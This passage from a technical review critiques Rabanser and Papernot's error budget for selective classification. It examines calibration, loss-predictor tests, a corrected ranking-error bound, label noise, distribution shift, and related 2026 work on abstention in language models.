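Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on Gemma 3 4B, Google's open-weight language model with four billion parameters, using its probability for the first token of its answer as the confidence score. They report that temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not change the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, E-AURC was 0.122 after scaling, but elsewhere the paper gives an unscaled figure of 0.107 for the same model and exam. If both figures come from the same questions,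 scaling made the ranking about 14% worse, which contradicts the reported result. The questions may differ, though, because fitting T required setting some aside. The ensemble's improvement could have come from fine-tuning rather than averaging, so a single fine-tuned copy would have been the right comparison.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Calibrating a model within subgroups can improve selective accuracy even when the model is already calibrated overall. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every scan from two hospitals, in equal numbers, and is right on 98% of the scans from one and 82% from the other. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Calibrating each hospital separately would change the scores to 0.98 and 0.82, so the model would accept the first hospital's scans first. At half coverage, selective accuracy would rise from 90% to 98%.

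Multicalibration extends this idea to a large collection of overlapping subgroups, including ones that depend on a network's internal features. Gollakota and colleagues (2025) proved that it is closely linked to a practical test that trains a second model, the loss predictor, to estimate the chance that the first model's answer is wrong. The first model's own estimate of that chance is one minus its confidence. If the loss predictor can do much better than this estimate, the first model's scores are wrong on some identifiable set of inputs, and the converse also holds.

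The measure, called the advantage, is the first model's average squared error minus the loss predictor's. Each error is the difference between a model's estimate and the answer's score, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Rabanser and Papernot applied the test to ResNet-18 with all four approaches. They trained each classifier on 80% of the training data and the loss predictor on the remaining 20%. The predictor was a small network that took the 512 features from the classifier's second-to-last layer as input. They repeated the test after every pass through the training data and plotted how much the advantage had changed since the first pass.

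| Dataset | Change in the loss predictor's advantage |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near zero for all four approaches |
| CIFAR-100 | Large increase for MSP and temperature scaling, near zero for self-adaptive training and ensembles |
| StanfordCars | Larger still for MSP and temperature scaling, noticeable for self-adaptive training, near zero for ensembles |

This fits the E-AURC results, where ensembles did best. Rabanser and Papernot go further and treat a large advantage as proof of bad ranking, and the lack of one as proof that the model is close to the oracle, but neither inference holds in general.

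A model could be right on 80% of inputs, always with confidence 0.99, and wrong on the rest, always with confidence 0.90. Its ranking is perfect because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. But its confidence implies only a 0.10 chance of error on the wrong answers, so its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162. A perfect loss predictor has zero error, so it has an advantage of 0.162 over this model despite the model's perfect ranking. An increasing function that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 would remove this advantage without changing any decision to answer or abstain, at any coverage.

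The advantage combines the effects of two faults, scores that are too high or too low and scores that rank examples in the wrong order. The temperature-scaled networks might have served as a control, since scaling is meant to correct the first fault. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the main experiment, scaling lowered ECE only from 0.052 to 0.045, so much of the miscalibration probably remained. The plots also show only changes since the first pass, which hides any advantage present at the start.

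The opposite inference relies on Rabanser and Papernot's claim that ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage), where the advantage is that of the best available loss predictor. Their derivation contains a factor of 1/c, which they drop, arguing that c is at most 1. But dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so the factor has to stay.

The printed bound fails when a model makes a few very confident mistakes. Suppose a model has confidence 1 on the 5% of inputs it gets wrong and confidence 0.99 on the 95% it gets right. A perfect loss predictor has an advantage of about 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.32. At coverage 0.05, the model accepts only its mistakes, while a perfect ranker would accept only right answers, so the ranking error is 1, which exceeds the bound.

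A direct argument gives a bound that does hold. Let e(x) be the model's confidence minus its correctness probability η_h(x). The best possible loss predictor knows η_h, and its advantage works out to the average of e² over all inputs. Let A again be the set the model accepts and R the set a perfect ranker would accept. The model accepts the inputs with the highest confidence, so its average confidence on A is at least as high as on R. R can therefore have the higher accuracy only because of the errors e on inputs that are in one set and not the other, and these make up at most a share 2c of all inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

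ranking error ≤ √(2 × advantage / c)

This bound matches the printed one at full coverage and gets weaker as coverage falls. If the loss predictor's advantage is 0.005, the bound is 0.14 at coverage 0.5 and 0.32 at coverage 0.1. A selective classifier that answers only its most confident tenth of inputs could therefore have a serious ranking problem even if the loss predictor barely beats it.

The bound also assumes the best possible predictor, and a small network trained on a fifth of the data may miss patterns that a better one would find. Even a model with no ranking error would not come near the oracle if the labels are noisy, as in the earlier case where every input has a correctness probability of 0.8.

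The loss predictor could support a more direct test. Its estimates are a confidence score, so an engineer could rank the test inputs by them and compare the resulting E-AURC with the original score's. Both rankings would cover the same answers from the same classifier, so neither overconfidence nor a difference in accuracy could affect the result.

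## What should a practitioner change, and what does each change buy?

In an appendix, Rabanser and Papernot give engineers a checklist of remedies for each term of their error budget, starting with improvements to the model. Starting with the easier checks makes more sense, because a small test set or a change in the data can look like a fault in the model. The table follows that order. Rabanser and Papernot tested only a few of the remedies. For noise and shift, they measured the damage but tested no remedies.

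| What to work on | Remedies on the checklist | Tested in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and threshold | More validation data, confidence intervals, averaging thresholds over several data splits | None |
| Distribution shift | Shift detection, importance weighting, domain adaptation, adapting the model during use | Harm only |
| Label noise | Several labels per input, relabelling, noise-robust losses | Harm only |
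| Model | Larger networks, pre-training, distillation from a stronger model, data augmentation | Larger networks |
| Score | Ensembles, self-adaptive training, a trained correctness score, conformal methods | Ensembles and self-adaptive training |

### Measure the curve and check the sample

An engineer should first plot selective accuracy and the oracle bound against coverage on held-out data, then measure the gap between them at the coverage the application needs. When comparing models of different accuracy, the engineer should also divide each model's E-AURC by the value that random ranking would give, −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy at full coverage.

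Suppose the engineer uses 1,000 validation inputs to choose a threshold for a coverage of 0.8. The coverage in use then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points, which is rarely a problem.

Accuracy estimates are much less certain at low coverage than at full coverage. At a coverage of 0.2, the model answers only 200 of the 1,000 inputs, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for all 1,000. Reducing the margin to 4.3 points at this coverage would take 5,000 validation inputs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval on the checklist is often narrower. If 190 of the 200 answers are right, the exact interval runs from about 91% to 98%.

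Low coverage can leave very few answers for measuring accuracy. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) aimed for 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and chose each language model's threshold on 1,272 of them. On those questions, one model reached 81.0% accuracy at 1.7% coverage, or about 21 answers. On 1,273 new questions, its accuracy fell to 72.2%, below the target. A second model, trained with their own method, scored 78.9% on both sets. They attribute the difference to how well the models generalize, but the first model answered only about 18 of the new questions and got 13 right. One more right answer would have put it above the target, and the exact interval for its accuracy runs from 47% to 90%.

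Tied scores can also limit the choice of threshold. Luo and colleagues had the models write their confidence as a number, and a third model, trained only to answer correctly, nearly always wrote 1.0. Even the strictest threshold left its MedQA accuracy at 66.6%. Rabanser and Papernot suggest breaking ties with higher numerical precision or a little random noise. Higher precision can restore an order that rounding destroyed, but noise only picks among the tied inputs at random, so on average it doesn't raise selective accuracy.

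### Look for shift

Rabanser and Papernot first studied shift on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. They altered only the test points, shearing them sideways, rotating them by 30 degrees, or moving them by a fixed amount. They then used CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, to CIFAR-10 images at five severity levels. Their third test was Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images.

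In all three tests, shift moved the curve further below its own oracle bound, and stronger shifts widened the gap more. A curve measured at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the curve at another. The wider gap doesn't prove that the ranking got worse, because a model that makes more mistakes has more of them to rank wrongly.

Statistical tests can detect a shift without new labels by comparing the features of new and old inputs, but they can't show whether abstention still works. With a few hundred labeled inputs from the new hospital, an engineer could check that more directly by redrawing the curve.

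The evidence for the remedies is weaker. In their conclusion, Rabanser and Papernot say their experiments show that robust training can reduce this part of the gap, but they ran no such training. They also didn't test importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. It can't help with inputs unlike anything in the training set, such as images from a new type of scanner.

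Later work suggests caution about robust training. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one popular variant was more accurate than the standard method in one training setup (76.7% against 75.3%) but had a worse AUGRC (0.067 against 0.061). Higher accuracy alone would have lowered AUGRC, so the variant's ranking must have been worse. Their own method, which trains the network to keep both its answer and its certainty stable under attack, improved both figures, to 78.8% and 0.053.

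Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, designed a confidence score for shifted data. Ideally, the score would be the ratio of how common inputs like x are among the model's right answers to how common they are among its wrong ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, accepting the inputs with the highest ratios lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers accepted. The ratio equals

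[η_h / (1 − η_h)] × [(1 − a) / a]

so it puts inputs in the same order as the correctness probability η_h, just as a perfect ranker would.

Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from labeled examples. One version measures how much closer a new input's internal features are to those of examples the model got right than to those of examples it got wrong. They add this to the margin between the top two logits. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, the table gives E-AURC divided by its value under random ranking.

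| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet plus corrupted images | Average, ImageNet and six shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.542 | 0.328 | 0.387 |
| Top-two margin | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.200 |
| Margin plus distances | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.163 |

The classifier's answers are the same in every row, so the whole improvement comes from ranking. The improvement is proportionally larger on ordinary ImageNet than on the corrupted images, which suggests a better score in general rather than a specific cure for shift. The margin alone also provides more than four fifths of the average improvement, and it needs no labeled examples. (It ranks inputs as MSP would at a temperature close to zero, so temperature matters far more here than it did on CIFAR-100.)

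The gains were much smaller on text. On Amazon product reviews with shift, the best combination lowered the normalized score only from 0.401 to 0.387, and the margin alone was slightly worse than MSP.

### Estimate the label noise

To study noise, Rabanser and Papernot used the two moons dataset again and raised the noise level from 0.1 to 1.5, which made the crescents overlap. The accuracy–coverage curve fell as the noise grew. They also tested on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add new human labels to the CIFAR images, and plotted curves for the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. The curves were again lower where the labels were noisier.

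The two-moons result is the cleaner of the two because the experimenters controlled the overlap directly. Images that annotators disagree about may be hard to classify without having noisy labels in the theorem's sense. An expert or a better network could perhaps tell two similar animals apart in a photo that confuses casual annotators.

The same doubt applies to their test of Gemma 3 4B on the MMLU exam. They used agreement between humans and language models to pick out the easiest and "noisiest" quarters of the questions. E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest, against 0.107 overall. They attribute the difference to label noise, but disagreement may only mean that a question is difficult, since most exam questions have one defensible answer.

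Rabanser and Papernot don't give the accuracy on each quarter, and differences in accuracy could explain much of the contrast in E-AURC. If the model was 95% accurate on the easiest quarter, a random ranking would have an E-AURC of 0.049 there. The measured 0.018 would then be 37% of the random value, about the same as for the whole exam. The ranking on the noisiest quarter was poor at any accuracy, because a random ranking's E-AURC is never above 0.368 and the measured 0.316 is at least 86% of that. Noisy labels could cause this, but so could a model guessing at hard questions.

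Repeated labels help separate the two, though raw disagreement overstates the noise. If annotators choose the more likely of two labels 80% of the time, two of them disagree on 32% of inputs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while the best classifier is wrong on only 20%. Using the majority vote of three annotators as the label would cut that 20% to about 10%, but only by changing the target from one person's opinion to a consensus, which may not be what the application needs.

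Rabanser and Papernot also recommend noise-robust losses, which limit the influence of doubtful training labels, as a way to reduce Bayes noise. By definition, no classifier can reduce Bayes noise, but these losses might reduce approximation error by producing a better classifier. The paper doesn't test them.

Relabeling the test set can change the measured gap too. The most confident errors are worth checking first, since some may be labeling mistakes, as in Traub and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. An engineer should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, since fixing only the apparent errors would inflate accuracy.

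### Improve the model

On the two moons dataset, a small neural network came closer to the oracle bound than logistic regression did. Logistic regression can only separate the classes with a straight line, which leaves part of each crescent on the wrong side. Its confidence increases with distance from the line, so it makes some of these mistakes with high confidence.

Larger networks also helped on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing the small convolutional network with ResNet-18, which cut E-AURC for MSP from 0.086 to 0.033. This change almost certainly improved the ranking as well as the accuracy. Random ranking gives an E-AURC of at most 0.368, so the small network's E-AURC is at least 23% of its random-ranking value. For ResNet-18's E-AURC to be that large a share of its own random-ranking value, its accuracy would have to be about 85%, and it usually reaches less than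 80% on CIFAR-100.

The results for Gemma 3 are different. Rabanser and Papernot compared the versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Exam | Parameters | Accuracy | E-AURC | Random-ranking value | E-AURC / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |
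| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |

Rabanser and Papernot correctly conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. But relative to a random ranking, the larger model is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its gap is smaller because it makes fewer mistakes. That is still a good reason to use it, but an engineer who wants better abstention would need to make a different change.

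Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found a similar pattern on factual questions with free-form answers. They split the change in a language model's errors exactly into the net number of answers that training corrects and the number of originally wrong answers that the model replaces by declining. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training then corrects five answers on balance, and the model declines 25 questions, 20 of which it originally got wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 20 = 15 errors among 75 answers, or 20%. Calculating both parts requires only an ordinary test set, whereas the error budget requires the correctness probabilities.

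They applied this split to TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. At the same coverage, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with a confidence threshold. With the best of the scores tested, though, the threshold was just as good at selecting questions to decline, since the original model had been wrong on about 84% of the declined questions in both cases. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

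Zhang and colleagues then trained three models for accuracy alone and added a confidence threshold afterwards. At equal coverage, the error rate fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, even though the training often weakened the model's own confidence signals. A separate correctness predictor weakened less, because they refitted it to each trained model's internal activations. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore refit the score too.

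Training for accuracy can also worsen AURC (lower is better) on unfamiliar questions. Luo and colleagues trained a model for correctness on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Its AURC improved from 0.60 to 0.56 on that kind of question but worsened from 0.44 to 0.47 on six other benchmarks.

According to the checklist, pre-training also sometimes harms selective classification, and strong data augmentation can harm it for some minority classes. The only safe course is to redraw the curve after each change.

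### Improve the score

Ensembles reduced E-AURC the most in Rabanser and Papernot's comparison of scores, but an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. Computing the margin between the top two logits takes almost no extra work, so it is worth trying first. Their checklist also includes a small extra network that predicts whether each answer is right, like the loss predictor in their calibration experiments, but they never ranked inputs by such a network's output.

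Rabanser and Papernot also list conformal methods, which use held-out data to provide statistical guarantees, as a way to improve ranking. But a standard conformal p-value depends only on where an input's score falls among the held-out scores, so it can help set a threshold but can't reverse the order of two inputs.

For language models, the best evidence that ranking matters more than calibration comes from Luo and colleagues. Their method rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with more weight on answers that rank higher in confidence, so confident mistakes get the largest penalty. On HotPotQA it had a better AURC than a model trained for both correctness and calibration (0.44 against 0.51), even though the calibrated model had a far better ECE (0.05 against 0.24). Accuracy at full coverage was similar, so the difference in AURC came mostly from ranking. On the six other benchmarks,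 the new method's AURC was 0.41, against 0.44 for the untrained model.

These 2026 studies support some of the error budget's practical advice, particularly on ranking, but none of them tests the decomposition or estimates its five terms.

### Limits of the checklist

The budget counts every mistake equally, so a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that weighting mistakes unequally would require a new oracle bound and a new decomposition. Theoretical work in this direction includes *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026), which considers abstention with a separate error limit for each class.

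Free-form text is another open problem. Researchers have not settled on how to turn the probabilities of a whole passage into one confidence score, and small changes to a prompt can change the results more than the effect being studied. Rabanser and Papernot avoided this by using multiple-choice exams. Zhang and colleagues moved beyond multiple choice to short factual answers, which another language model could mark right or wrong. Long answers are harder to mark because they may be partly right.

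A model can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. With an overall coverage of 0.8, it might answer for 85% of the majority and only 35% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap separately for each group, checking whether the score relies on spurious features, and documenting what happens to the people whose cases the model declines. Institutions could also use a model's supposed uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people they don't want to serve.
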